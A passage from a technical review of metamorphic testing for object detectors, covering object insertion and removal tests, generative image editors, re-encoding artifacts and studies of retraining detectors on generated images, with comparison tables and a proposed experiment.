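where i is the original photograph, i′ is the picture without the object, and t is the detection of the object that was there. If the tester removes the cyclist from the street scene, the detector should still report the two cars and the woman, and nothing new.

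Removal partly answers the realism objection, because the picture with more objects is now a real photograph. Suppose the detector misses the woman in the original photograph but finds her once the cyclist is removed. Anyone can confirm that she is in the photograph, and the developer can't blame the miss on an artificial image. If the detector instead finds her in the original but misses her after the removal, the failure is on an edited picture and the objection still applies.

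Removal yields fewer tests than insertion. Removing one object at a time from a photograph with four objects gives four tests, while inserting objects into the same photograph can give hundreds. Removal software also has to generate the background that the object hid, and it may leave the object's shadow on the road. *Controllable Multi-Object Insertion for Detection Data Augmentation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four removal tools and describes one of them, LaMa, as fast and good at filling large holes but not designed to deal with shadows and reflections.

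*ObjTest*, a software project for testing detectors, removes objects with LaMa and can also insert or replace them. For insertion, a program strips the background from pictures of objects, a person selects the clean cutouts, and a script pastes them into photographs. For replacement, LaMa erases an object and the script pastes another in its place. The project tested three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector on COCO, PASCAL VOC and BDD100K, a collection of driving images. Its instructions do not include error rates.

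Unlike MetaOD, ObjTest checks the detector's output against labels. It starts from labelled photographs and writes a new label file for each changed image, adding the inserted object or deleting the removed one. The tester then scores the detector in the usual way.

The labels show whether a lost box was a real miss or a correction, but the score on the changed images also includes every error the detector was already making. Suppose a photograph has ten labelled objects and the detector finds the same eight before and after an insertion. The new image is scored with two misses, neither caused by the inserted object. To isolate the insertion's effect, the tester has to score the original photographs too and compare the results object by object. Relying on labels also gives up the main advantage of metamorphic testing, which is that it doesn't need them.

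ObjTest measures naturalness with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features from a trained neural network. A lower value means the sets are more alike. The features can capture shapes and textures that MetaOD's gradient histograms don't, but FID gives one number for the whole set. A developer therefore can't use it to judge whether a particular image, such as one in which the detector missed a cyclist, looks real.

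It's also unclear how insertion compares with other metamorphic tests. In *An empirical study of fault detection effectiveness of metamorphic testing*, Qiu, Wang and Poon (2023) divided existing methods for testing detectors into input-driven and output-driven ones. They compared the methods on several types of detector, using three measures of how well a method exposes faults, and the input-driven methods did better. The abstract gives neither the scores nor the group that includes insertion. The group can't be inferred from the names alone, because MetaOD changes the input but uses the detector's output to decide where the new object goes. The result is therefore not evidence for or against insertion. Journals have continued to publish tests for detectors, including *Semantic-aware testing for object detection systems* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026).

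### Shadows and reflections

Pasting an object into an image leaves every pixel outside the cut-out unchanged. This makes the test easy to interpret, because a cyclist elsewhere in the scene is identical before and after the insertion. It also makes pasted objects look fake. A real car darkens the road beneath it and may be reflected in a shop window, so a realistic insertion has to change pixels outside the car.

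Generative image editors can insert or remove objects. The user supplies a photograph and an instruction such as "add a parked car on the right", and the editor produces a new picture, often with a suitable shadow for the car. But the editor may also make changes the user didn't request, such as altering a woman's coat, moving a sign or erasing a cyclist. If the detector then doesn't report the cyclist, the cause may be the edit rather than an error by the detector.

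In *PhysInsert*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image-editing model on pairs of images showing how a scene should change when an object is added. They rendered complete three-dimensional scenes with and without a particular object, keeping the camera, the lights and everything else fixed. The rendering software recalculated the shadows and reflections each time. The collection has 12,951 pairs. Because the objects came from finished scenes, they were already in sensible places and didn't float or cut into the furniture.

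During training, the editor also had to predict two maps, one showing where the object is and one showing where the scene around it changes. Gong and colleagues calculated the second map by subtracting one picture of the pair from the other and leaving out the object and its immediate border, which left mostly shadows and reflections. In one example, the correct picture shows an added drinks can reflected in a glass that was already there. A physically correct insertion can therefore change how an existing object looks without covering it. The conditions of the insertion relation don't include this case.

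Gong and colleagues compared their editor with others on 400 cases from scenes it hadn't seen. The instructions described the object's place in words:

| Editor | Overlap with the correct object area | Typical error per colour value (0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysInsert | 56% | 15 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 48% | 18 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 44% | 28 |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 32% | 27 |

The overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) of the drawn object and the correct one, measured on their exact outlines. The last column gives the average error, converted from the reported PSNR, a standard measure of how closely two pictures match.

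These low overlaps matter for testing because an object that lands beside its intended place may cover something the detector had found. The tester therefore has to check both before and after the edit that the inserted object doesn't overlap those the detector had found. When the researchers gave PhysInsert a box instead of a description, the overlap with the intended place rose to 69%.

The colour errors are harder to interpret because they cover the whole picture, including the new object. An editor that draws a perfect chair one metre too far to the left gets a large error even if it leaves the rest of the room unchanged. In a separate study, 27 participants rated PhysInsert highest for lighting, perspective and pose, but it was only competitive with the other editors at preserving the background.

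The rendered pairs could be more useful than the editor for testing detectors. The two pictures in each pair differ only in the object and its physical effects, so editing errors could not explain a change in a detector's output. Gong and colleagues used a detector only to locate the inserted object and did not check whether it still found the other objects. A tester could check this by running a detector on both pictures in each pair and comparing the outputs. The scenes are computer graphics, though, so a developer could still argue that the detector would do better on photographs.

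### Re-encoding the whole picture

An editor can change the rest of a photograph even when it generates new content only in the chosen region. Many editors are latent diffusion models, in which an encoder compresses the photograph to a small grid of numbers, a diffusion model fills in the chosen part of the grid, and a decoder turns the entire grid back into pixels.

In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) measured how this compression changes the parts of an image outside the edited region. The grid can't hold very fine detail such as camera noise, so the decoder redraws the whole picture with some of that detail missing. The difference is usually hard to see, but in one example an edit to a person's nose also distorted an eye. Encoding and decoding photographs without editing them reproduced 97% of the shift in fine detail outside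 the edited region, so the shift comes almost entirely from compression.

Nebioglu and colleagues were studying programs that judge whether a picture is AI-generated, and found that many of them depend on this shift. The table shows how often one such program called an image fake:

| Image | Called fake |
|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 1% |
| Photograph encoded and decoded, with no edit | 91% |
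| Photograph with an edited region | 89% |
| The same edit, with the original pixels restored elsewhere | 11% |

The numbers show that a neural network can react strongly to a change that people barely notice. These programs don't look for cars or pedestrians, though, so the numbers aren't evidence that re-encoding makes an object detector miss objects. In an object detector, re-encoding would most likely affect objects whose scores are already close to the threshold, as with a re-saved JPEG.

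A tester can measure the effect by encoding and decoding the background image without inserting anything, then running the detector on the result. This control replaces re-saving the background when the test images come from a latent diffusion model.

### Copying the original pixels back

Nebioglu and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, which they call Inpainting Exchange. It keeps the edited pixels inside a mask and copies the original ones back everywhere else:

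result = mask × edited image + (1 − mask) × original image

The mask is 1 where the edit should remain and 0 elsewhere. Using this mask raised structural similarity to the original photograph from 0.81 to 0.92 (the maximum is 1) on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Several common tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, have similar options. For an insertion test, the mask restores the main advantage of pasting, since every object outside it is again identical in the two images.

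Copying back the original pixels outside the mask can also remove the shadow that was the reason for using a generative editor. Suppose the editor adds a car whose shadow reaches the feet of a woman standing on the pavement. If the mask ends at the car's outline, copying back erases the shadow and the car looks pasted again. Extending the mask to cover the shadow preserves it, but also keeps the woman's feet as the editor redrew them, which makes the comparison less certain. The easiest solution is to put the car where its shadow reaches no detected object and draw the mask around both the car and its shadow.

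Softening the edge of the mask made no difference to the programs that detect AI-generated images, but an object detector might respond to a visible seam, as it might to the outline of a pasted cut-out. Seams are most likely when the editor has changed the colours of the whole picture, because the kept region then no longer matches its surroundings.

Finally, the remedy needs a mask and two pictures that line up exactly. Some commercial editors redraw the entire picture and don't report which region they meant to change, so Nebioglu and colleagues could not include them. The tester could build a mask from the differences between the two pictures, but would have to decide which differences belong to the new object. If the editor also shifted the scene by a few pixels, copying the original back can cut objects in two or duplicate parts of them.

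### Using a detector to judge the editor

Huang and colleagues ran almost the same comparison as an insertion test, but used it to find faults in image editors. Their own system, SceneP2F, adds a requested number of objects of given classes to a photograph. It first plans a box for each new object, and then a diffusion model draws the objects inside those boxes.

To count the objects an editor added, they ran Grounding DINO, fine-tuned on each dataset, on the photograph before and after the edit. They paired boxes of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5. They counted each unpaired box in the edited photograph as an inserted object, and each unpaired box in the original as an object the editor had failed to preserve.

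MetaOD would count that lost box as a missed detection, and so as the detector's error, because it assumes that the existing objects haven't changed. Huang and colleagues do the same calculation and differ only in assuming that the detector works, so they attribute the lost box to the editor.

Their results suggest that this assumption is doubtful for crowded aerial photographs. In a separate check against labels, the detector found 97% of the objects in UAVDT, a set of traffic images taken from drones, and 95% in BDD100K, but only 79% in VisDrone, another set of drone images. VisDrone also produced the largest errors in the number of objects added:

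| Editor | UAVDT | VisDrone | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SceneP2F | 0.8 | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 7.0 | 25.6 | 7.8 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, not retrained | 5.6 | 19.9 | 5.5 |

Each figure is the average difference between the number of objects requested and the number of new boxes. The requests were spread equally from one object to five, so they averaged three. An editor that returned every photograph unchanged would produce no new boxes and have an error of about 3. SceneP2F's error on VisDrone was 7.5, so the detector must often have reported far more new boxes than the number of objects requested.

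Some of these boxes may be new objects drawn by the editor, but others are probably existing objects whose detections changed. Drone images contain many tiny vehicles, and a shift of a few pixels can take a tiny box below the IoU limit, so the same vehicle is counted as one lost object and one inserted object. The detector may also find a faint car in one version of the image but not the other. Huang and colleagues' count can't separate these causes, and they report no total for the lost boxes.

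The editors changed the background, although they were all told to leave it alone. On BDD100K, the typical colour error outside the edited regions was about 7 levels out of 255 for SceneP2F, 10 for FLUX.2-dev and 16 for Qwen-Image-Edit. Huang and colleagues say that a newer commercial editor, GPT-Image-2.5-Pro, seems better than SceneP2F at parts of the task, but they did not include it in their measurements.

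To decide who is at fault for a lost box, a tester can look at the object in the edited picture, then restore the original pixels everywhere except at the inserted object and run the detector again:

| Lost object in the edited picture | After restoring the original pixels | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| erased or deformed | found | the editor damaged the object |
| looks intact | found | the detector reacted to small changes made by the editor |
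| looks intact | still lost | the detector reacted to the inserted object |

Only the last row shows a violation of the insertion relation in its original sense. The middle row also shows a weakness in the detector, since a person can see the object in both pictures, but the weakness is in handling slight changes in image quality. If the editor erased the object and the detector still reports nothing after the object's pixels are restored, both have failed. As with MetaOD, someone also has to confirm that the first detection was correct.

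### Training on SceneP2F's images

SceneP2F's main purpose is to produce training data. More than 90% of the labelled objects in UAVDT are cars, so detectors get little practice with buses and trucks. Huang and colleagues added either two buses or two trucks to 40% of the training images, combined the results with the originals and trained a YOLO11-L detector. They did the same with pasted cut-outs and with X-Paste, which pastes in objects drawn by a diffusion model. The table gives average precision at an IoU of 0.5 for the class they added:

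| Training images | Buses | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 22.9 | 7.2 |
| With pasted cut-outs | 26.8 | 6.6 |
| With X-Paste | 28.3 | 9.4 |
| With SceneP2F | 31.0 | 12.2 |

SceneP2F improved detection of both classes the most, while ordinary pasting slightly hurt the detection of trucks. But the better drawing may not explain the whole advantage. For SceneP2F, the researchers chose photographs by the number of objects in them and reserved a tenth of the selection for difficult scenes, whereas for pasted cut-outs they sampled frames from each video sequence. A fairer comparison would use the same photographs for every method.

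The benefit was mostly limited to the added class. Adding buses raised the mean over the three vehicle classes from 34.1 to 37.1, and the gain for buses accounts for 2.7 of those 3 points. Adding trucks raised the score for trucks by 5 points but the mean by only 1, which implies that the scores for cars and buses fell by about 2 points combined. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the retrained detectors were less likely to stop detecting an existing object after another was inserted.

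### Generated objects on the road

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* also uses generated objects, but tests whether a detector finds the new object. The researchers began with 179 photographs from LostAndFound, a collection of street scenes with toys, boxes and other obstacles on the road. They used a diffusion model to replace the obstacle in each photograph with an object generated from up to four random nouns. They did this 20 times per photograph and kept 3,539 images after removing the failures by hand, including some in which the model had erased an original object.

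Four of the five detectors were open-vocabulary, so the researchers had to choose a text prompt. With "object on the street", the detectors missed these shares of the obstacles:

| Detector | Real obstacles missed | Generated obstacles missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 9% | 26% |
| MDETR | 10% | 31% |
| YOLO-World | 26% | 49% |
| OmDet-Turbo | 30% | 26% |
| Faster R-CNN (no prompt) | 79% | 38% |

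Faster R-CNN did badly on the real obstacles, probably because it can detect only COCO's classes, which leave out many things that fall onto roads. The prompt affected the results as much as the choice of detector did. YOLO-World missed 88% of the real obstacles when the prompt was just "object", while Grounding DINO missed 14% of the real and 16% of the generated ones. Insertion tests of detectors that take text prompts should therefore keep the prompt fixed.

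Some of the generated obstacles may have counted as missed even though the detector found them. The labels kept the original obstacle's box, and a detection had to overlap that box by more than 0.5 to count. If the diffusion model drew a smaller object inside the box, a detection that fit the new object exactly could fail. The researchers ran into this problem in a related experiment, where they lowered the threshold to 0.1.

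An object's position affected detection more than its type did. The researchers generated 2,000 versions of each of several scenes, with random objects at random places on the road. Grounding DINO repeatedly missed objects in some areas and found nearly all of them in others. The pattern also appeared on a second dataset, where every object was a robot. The difficult areas varied with the scene, the detector and the prompt, so a tester can't rely on a single map of them.

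These experiments also provide some evidence on the realism objection. The researchers ranked the scenes by how often detectors missed the obstacle, and compared the ranking for real obstacles with those for four sets of generated ones. The correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scenes that were hard with a real obstacle tended to be hard with a generated one too, though with many exceptions. Correlations between the generated sets were about 0.9 or higher, but those sets all had the new object in the same place. An insertion test would need the equivalent comparison for the loss of existing objects, which nobody appears to have made.

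A set of small controls checked whether Grounding DINO was detecting the objects or just traces of the editing:

| Added to the road | Detected |
|---|---|
| White oval | 175 of 179 |
| Grey oval | 162 of 179 |
| Patch of road copied from elsewhere in the photograph | 1 of 16 |
| Failed edit with no visible object | 0 of 21 |

The failed edits suggest that traces left by the diffusion model don't trigger a detection on their own, and the copied patches suggest that a sharp edge alone rarely does. But Grounding DINO detected plain grey ovals exactly as often as it detected the real obstacles. These detections are arguably correct, since the prompt was "object on the street" and a grey oval on a road could well be an obstacle. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a generated object looks realistic.

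The 2,000 versions of one street closely resemble the 2018 experiment with the elephant, so a tester could reuse them to check whether a detector still finds the cars and pedestrians elsewhere in the scene, which the researchers did not report. The diffusion model redrew only a square around each new object, and the researchers put that square back into the original photograph, leaving everything outside it unchanged. If a detector stops detecting a pedestrian outside the square, the reason can't be that the model altered the pedestrian.

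## 2019 to 2026: what retraining on the generated images achieved

An insertion test produces thousands of images on which the detector failed, and the obvious next step is to train the detector on them. Retraining may make the detector more accurate on ordinary photographs, or it may keep the detector from missing existing objects when a new one appears. Studies of retraining have nearly always measured accuracy, and they have rarely counted the missed objects again afterward.

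### MetaOD's retraining experiment

*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019), Wang and Su's first paper on MetaOD, includes a small retraining experiment. They trained SSD MobileNet for 200,000 steps on 900 driving photographs from Berkeley DeepDrive, then used MetaOD to generate 18,707 synthetic images on which it violated the insertion relation. After that they trained the detector for another 10,000 steps in three different ways and measured its mAP on 100 real photographs:

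| Images used in the extra training | mAP |
|---|---|
| The 900 original photographs | 9.3 |
| The originals and 900 failing synthetic images | 10.5 |
| The originals and 900 synthetic images not selected for failure | 8.6 |

All three versions had the same number of extra training steps, so longer training can't explain the gain from 9.3 to 10.5. The third version tests whether any 900 additional pictures would have helped. Its pictures lowered the score by 0.7 points, so the gain seems to depend on choosing images that made the detector fail.

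However, the 900 failing images may also have contained more labelled cars than the 900 unselected ones, because MetaOD finds more errors in crowded scenes. Using the same backgrounds for both sets would rule this out.

Wang and Su report no repeated runs, though the same training can produce a different score each time. *Data augmentation for vehicle detection with diffusion-based object inpainting*, a 2025 study of drone images by Snel, Eker and colleagues, repeated 32 kinds of training three times each. The standard deviation of the mAP was typically about 0.5 points, but it exceeded 1.2 for four of the 32. A gap of 1.2 points between two single runs is therefore suggestive but could be due to chance, and testing on only 100 photographs adds to the uncertainty.

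The detector was also very weak. It was trained on 900 photographs, less than 1% of the number in COCO's training set, and a detector with so little data may benefit from many kinds of extra variety. The experiment doesn't show whether a well-trained detector would also benefit.

Wang and Su left to future work the test of whether the retrained detector violated the insertion relation less often. Higher accuracy could lead to more violations rather than fewer, because a detector that finds more objects in the original photograph has more objects it could miss after an insertion.

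### Inserted objects without labels

MetaOD's synthetic images kept the labels of the background photographs, so the inserted car had no label and the training treated it as background. If the detector correctly reported the car, the training counted this as an error and adjusted the network to give such cars lower scores.

SSD is especially vulnerable to this problem. Its training treats every candidate box that matches no label as background, then concentrates on the background boxes that the network scores as most likely to be objects. This normally teaches the detector not to confuse a mailbox with a pedestrian, but it also teaches the detector to treat a clearly visible car as background if the car has no label.

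The missing labels may still do only modest damage. If a photograph has ten labelled objects, the original and its synthetic copy together contain 21 objects, and only the inserted one is unlabelled. The missing labels may help explain why the unselected images lowered the mAP, but the failing images had the same fault and raised the mAP.

Missing labels could also distort a later insertion test. A pasted car has a sharp outline that a real one lacks, so the detector could learn to ignore anything with such an outline. It would then still detect the other cars after a tester pasted something into the picture, and MetaOD would count that as a pass because it disregards the inserted object. A real car pulling up at the kerb might still disrupt detection of the other cars as much as before.

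The problem is easy to fix, because the program that inserts an object also sets its position and can write the bounding box automatically. *ObjTest* writes the boxes this way, although its instructions don't describe any retraining. The class YOLACT assigns to a MetaOD cut-out is less certain than the position, but a person can check each cut-out once and then use it in many images.

### Copy-paste augmentation

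Copy-paste augmentation also pastes objects into photographs, but it labels them. It is meant to give the detector more examples of a class that is rare in the training data. The 2017 experiments with groceries and the 2020 experiments on COCO used it.

Later versions paste in generated objects. Snel and colleagues report that X-Paste raised a detector's average precision on LVIS, a benchmark with many rare classes, by 1.9 points to 36.3, and by 4.0 points for the rare classes. Objects taken from 300,000 real pictures on the web gave a slightly larger overall gain of 2.3 points, so generated objects were nearly as useful as real ones.

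Snel and colleagues' own results were much less consistent. They took 1,000 drone photographs from VisDrone, in which cars greatly outnumber other vehicles, and used a diffusion model called AnyDoor to replace a car with a bus, a truck or a van from another frame. They labelled the new vehicle and kept the amount of training about the same throughout. Without any synthetic images, their YOLOX detector had an mAP of 23.7 on real photographs, at an unusually lenient IoU of 0.25. The table shows how the mAP changed as they added synthetic vehicles, in multiples of the number of real ones of that class:

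| Class added | 1× | 5× | 10× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | +1.6 | +1.9 | +2.5 | +0.7 |
| Trucks | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −2.7 |
| Vans | −3.4 | −2.0 | −5.9 | −8.3 |
| All three | −0.5 | −1.1 | −5.3 | −5.3 |

The number of added images doesn't explain the difference between buses and vans. There were 417 real buses and 2,192 real vans, so adding five synthetic buses for each real one meant adding 2,085, about as many as adding one synthetic van for each real one. The synthetic buses raised the mAP by 1.9 points, and the synthetic vans lowered it by 3.4.

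Snel and colleagues think the reason is that vans look like cars. In one of their experiments with added vans, the share of cars that the detector mistook for vans rose from 2% to 6%. The training photographs contain 27,447 cars and 2,192 vans, so mistaking 6% of those cars for vans would produce 1,647 false vans. Buses are easier to tell from cars, and the detector never labelled a car as a bus, with or without synthetic buses.

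Another likely cause of the decline at higher multiples is that all the synthetic images reuse the same 1,000 backgrounds, so the detector trains repeatedly on the same streets with one vehicle changed. MetaOD also makes many images from each photograph, so adding all 18,707 of its failing images to 900 originals could cause the same decline.

The largest overall gain, 3.4 points, came from adding generated vehicles of all three classes at the one-times amount, using a version of AnyDoor that the researchers had trained further on drone footage. Generated vehicles can help, but the gain depends heavily on the class and the amount. Snel and colleagues did not test whether adding a vehicle made the detector stop detecting others nearby.

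### Accuracy on altered images

A detector's accuracy on the altered images is closer to what an insertion test measures. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested traffic light detectors with 12 kinds of change to a photograph, including fog, motion blur and rotated lights. One change adds traffic lights by copying existing ones and pasting each copy a short distance to the side, with its own label.

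Lu and colleagues trained YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD on two collections of street images, then trained them again with some altered images mixed in. On altered test images, the retrained detectors had an mAP 67.5% higher on average. On unaltered test images, scores hardly changed. In the larger collection, three detectors gained 1.4% on average and Faster R-CNN lost 3.6%.

The 67.5% is an average over all 12 changes, so it is weak evidence about insertion. In the larger collection, the mAP rose by about 210% for rotated lights and 194% for fog, and these two account for much of the average. Lu and colleagues also show cases where a detector found an altered light but missed or mislabelled an unchanged one. If the altered light was added, this violates the insertion relation, but they don't report how many such cases there were before or after retraining.

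The largest improvement on inserted objects comes from Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTest*. They placed three-dimensional car models on the road in KITTI scenes, mainly to test systems that combine a camera with lidar. One of their detectors, Cascade R-CNN, used only the camera. They generated 1,000 test cases, added 200 of them to the original training data, and tested the retrained detector on the other 800. The scores are averages over five training runs:

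| Images added to the training data | AP on generated images |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| MetaOD's images | 60.0 |
| MultiTest's images, without a search for errors | 93.2 |
| MultiTest's images, with a search for errors | 94.9 |

Some or all of the rise in AP from 60 to 95 could come from the detector learning to recognise the inserted cars, which have labels and count towards the score. If half the cars in the test images were inserted, and the original detector found every real car but none of the inserted ones, its AP would be about 50. Learning to recognise the computer-drawn cars would then bring it close to 100 without changing the detection of any real car. Gao and colleagues don't give separate scores for real and inserted cars.

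They also kept an existing car in the evaluation unless an inserted car covered more than 90% of it. Some of the gain may therefore come from better detection of partly hidden cars, which is useful but isn't what the insertion relation tests.

The comparison with MetaOD is probably uneven too. Gao and colleagues give only one score for the detector before retraining, which suggests that they tested every version on MultiTest's images. If so, the version retrained on MultiTest's images had an advantage, because it was tested on the same kind of images. The detectors also had little to learn from MetaOD's images, since these lowered AP by an average of only 0.6 points across four detectors, compared with 18.5 for MultiTest's.

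The search for errors made little difference here. Retraining on images made without it already brought the detector to 93.2, whereas in Wang and Su's experiment retraining on unselected images made the detector worse. The labels on the inserted cars may be one reason for the different results, but the experiments differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

### Failures counted before and after

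Wang and colleagues, a different group from Wang and Su, measured the failure rate before and after retraining in their 2023 uncertainty-aware insertion test. They chose objects in COCO photographs that a version of YOLO detected reliably, and pasted other objects around each one hundreds of times at five distances. The failure rate is the share of these images in which the detector's result for the chosen object changed. It was 14.2% before retraining.

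They then retrained the detector on images with one to five pasted objects, placed either where insertions had caused failures or at random:

| Objects pasted into each training image | Failure rate, placed at failure locations | Failure rate, placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 13.1% |
| 3 | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 11.4% | 16.5% |

Retraining on images with three objects inserted at failure locations reduced failures by 27%. Random placement helped slightly at best, and with five objects it increased failures by 16%. This agrees with Wang and Su's finding that the choice of synthetic training images matters.

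The average hides a lot of change in both directions for individual objects, and some pedestrians became harder to detect. Even after the best retraining, 26% of the tested objects failed more often than before, and with random placement the share reached 40%. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting and conclude that retraining repairs only part of the data.

The second round of tests also appears to use the same photographs that supplied the retraining images. The detector may therefore have learned the contents of those photographs, which would help it find the same man again when someone pastes a phone beside him but wouldn't help it find a man in a new photograph. The study doesn't report accuracy on ordinary images, so retraining could have reduced that accuracy while lowering the failure rate.

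Some of the study's counts are hard to reconcile. For photographs of animals, the number of failures per 100 tests fell from 12.39 to 7.52 with one method, a drop of 4.87. But the study also reports 3.31 repaired failures and 1.84 new ones, a net drop of only 1.47. The mismatch may arise because the larger drop covers all the animals, while the smaller covers only those whose failures clustered in one place.

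### How often retraining reduced violations

Huang and colleagues' training experiment with SceneP2F, which improved the detection of rare vehicles, completes the evidence:

| Study | Detector | Data | Measure | Result | Violations counted before and after? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Su | SSD MobileNet | Berkeley DeepDrive | mAP on real photographs | 9.3 to 10.5 | no |
| Wang and colleagues | Bayesian YOLO | COCO | failure rate for chosen objects | 14.2% to 10.3% at best | yes |
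| Gao and colleagues | Cascade R-CNN | KITTI | AP on generated images | 60.2 to 94.9 | no |
| Lu and colleagues | four detectors | LISA and Bosch | mAP on altered images | up 67.5% on average | no |
| Snel and colleagues | YOLOX | VisDrone | mAP on real photographs | between 8.3 points lower and 3.4 higher | no |
| Huang and colleagues | YOLO11-L | UAVDT | AP for buses on real photographs | 22.9 to 31.0 | no |

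Only one of the six studies measured whether retraining reduced the errors that insertion tests find. It found a reduction of about a quarter at best, probably on photographs the detector had already seen. The other five report changes in accuracy, which may or may not have come with fewer of these errors. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* also proposes training detectors on the failures it found, but leaves this to future work.

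### An experiment that would measure it

A proper test would start from one well-trained detector and train it further in four ways, with the same number of steps each time:

| Extra training images | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Original photographs only | the effect of training for longer |
| Originals and random insertions, labelled | the effect of seeing inserted objects at all |
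| Originals and failing insertions, labelled | the effect of choosing failures |
| Originals and the same failing insertions, unlabelled | the effect of missing labels |

The random and failing insertions would use the same backgrounds, so that neither set had busier streets than the other.

The test images would need backgrounds and inserted objects that the detector had never seen in training. If the photographs come from video, the tester would have to keep whole recordings, and preferably whole neighbourhoods, out of the training data rather than split the frames at random, because two frames taken a second apart show nearly the same street. Some of the test objects should also come from another method of insertion. If a detector trained on pasted cut-outs improves only on pasted cut-outs, it has probably learned to recognise the pasting. The rendered pairs made for PhysInsert, which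 include shadows and reflections, would be a useful check.

Every version of the detector would then run on the same test pairs, with the positions of the inserted objects chosen at random beforehand. Testing only on images that made the old detector fail would exaggerate the improvement. Some of those failures happen by chance because a score is close to the threshold, and a new detector that was no better overall would pass many of them while failing on other images. If it failed on 400 of 1,000 images that the old detector had failed on, retraining would appear to have fixed 600 failures even though the detector was no better overall. It would also be worth searching for new failures in each retrained detector, since its weak spots may have moved.

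The main result would be the share of existing objects lost after an insertion, counting only labelled objects that every version of the detector finds in the background image. This prevents a detector from looking worse because it finds more objects, or better because it finds only the easy ones. The tester would count spurious detections separately, and would also report mAP on ordinary photographs, how many objects had become more likely to disappear, and how many had become less likely to.

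Each kind of training would need several runs. If scores vary between runs by 0.5 points, as they typically did for Snel and colleagues, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.3 points. A gap of 1.2 points, like Wang and Su's, would then be fairly convincing, at least for those test images. The computing time is manageable. Lu and colleagues took 14 hours on average to retrain a detector with one kind of altered image, using a server with four consumer graphics cards. At that rate, five runs of each of the four kinds of training would take just under 12 days.
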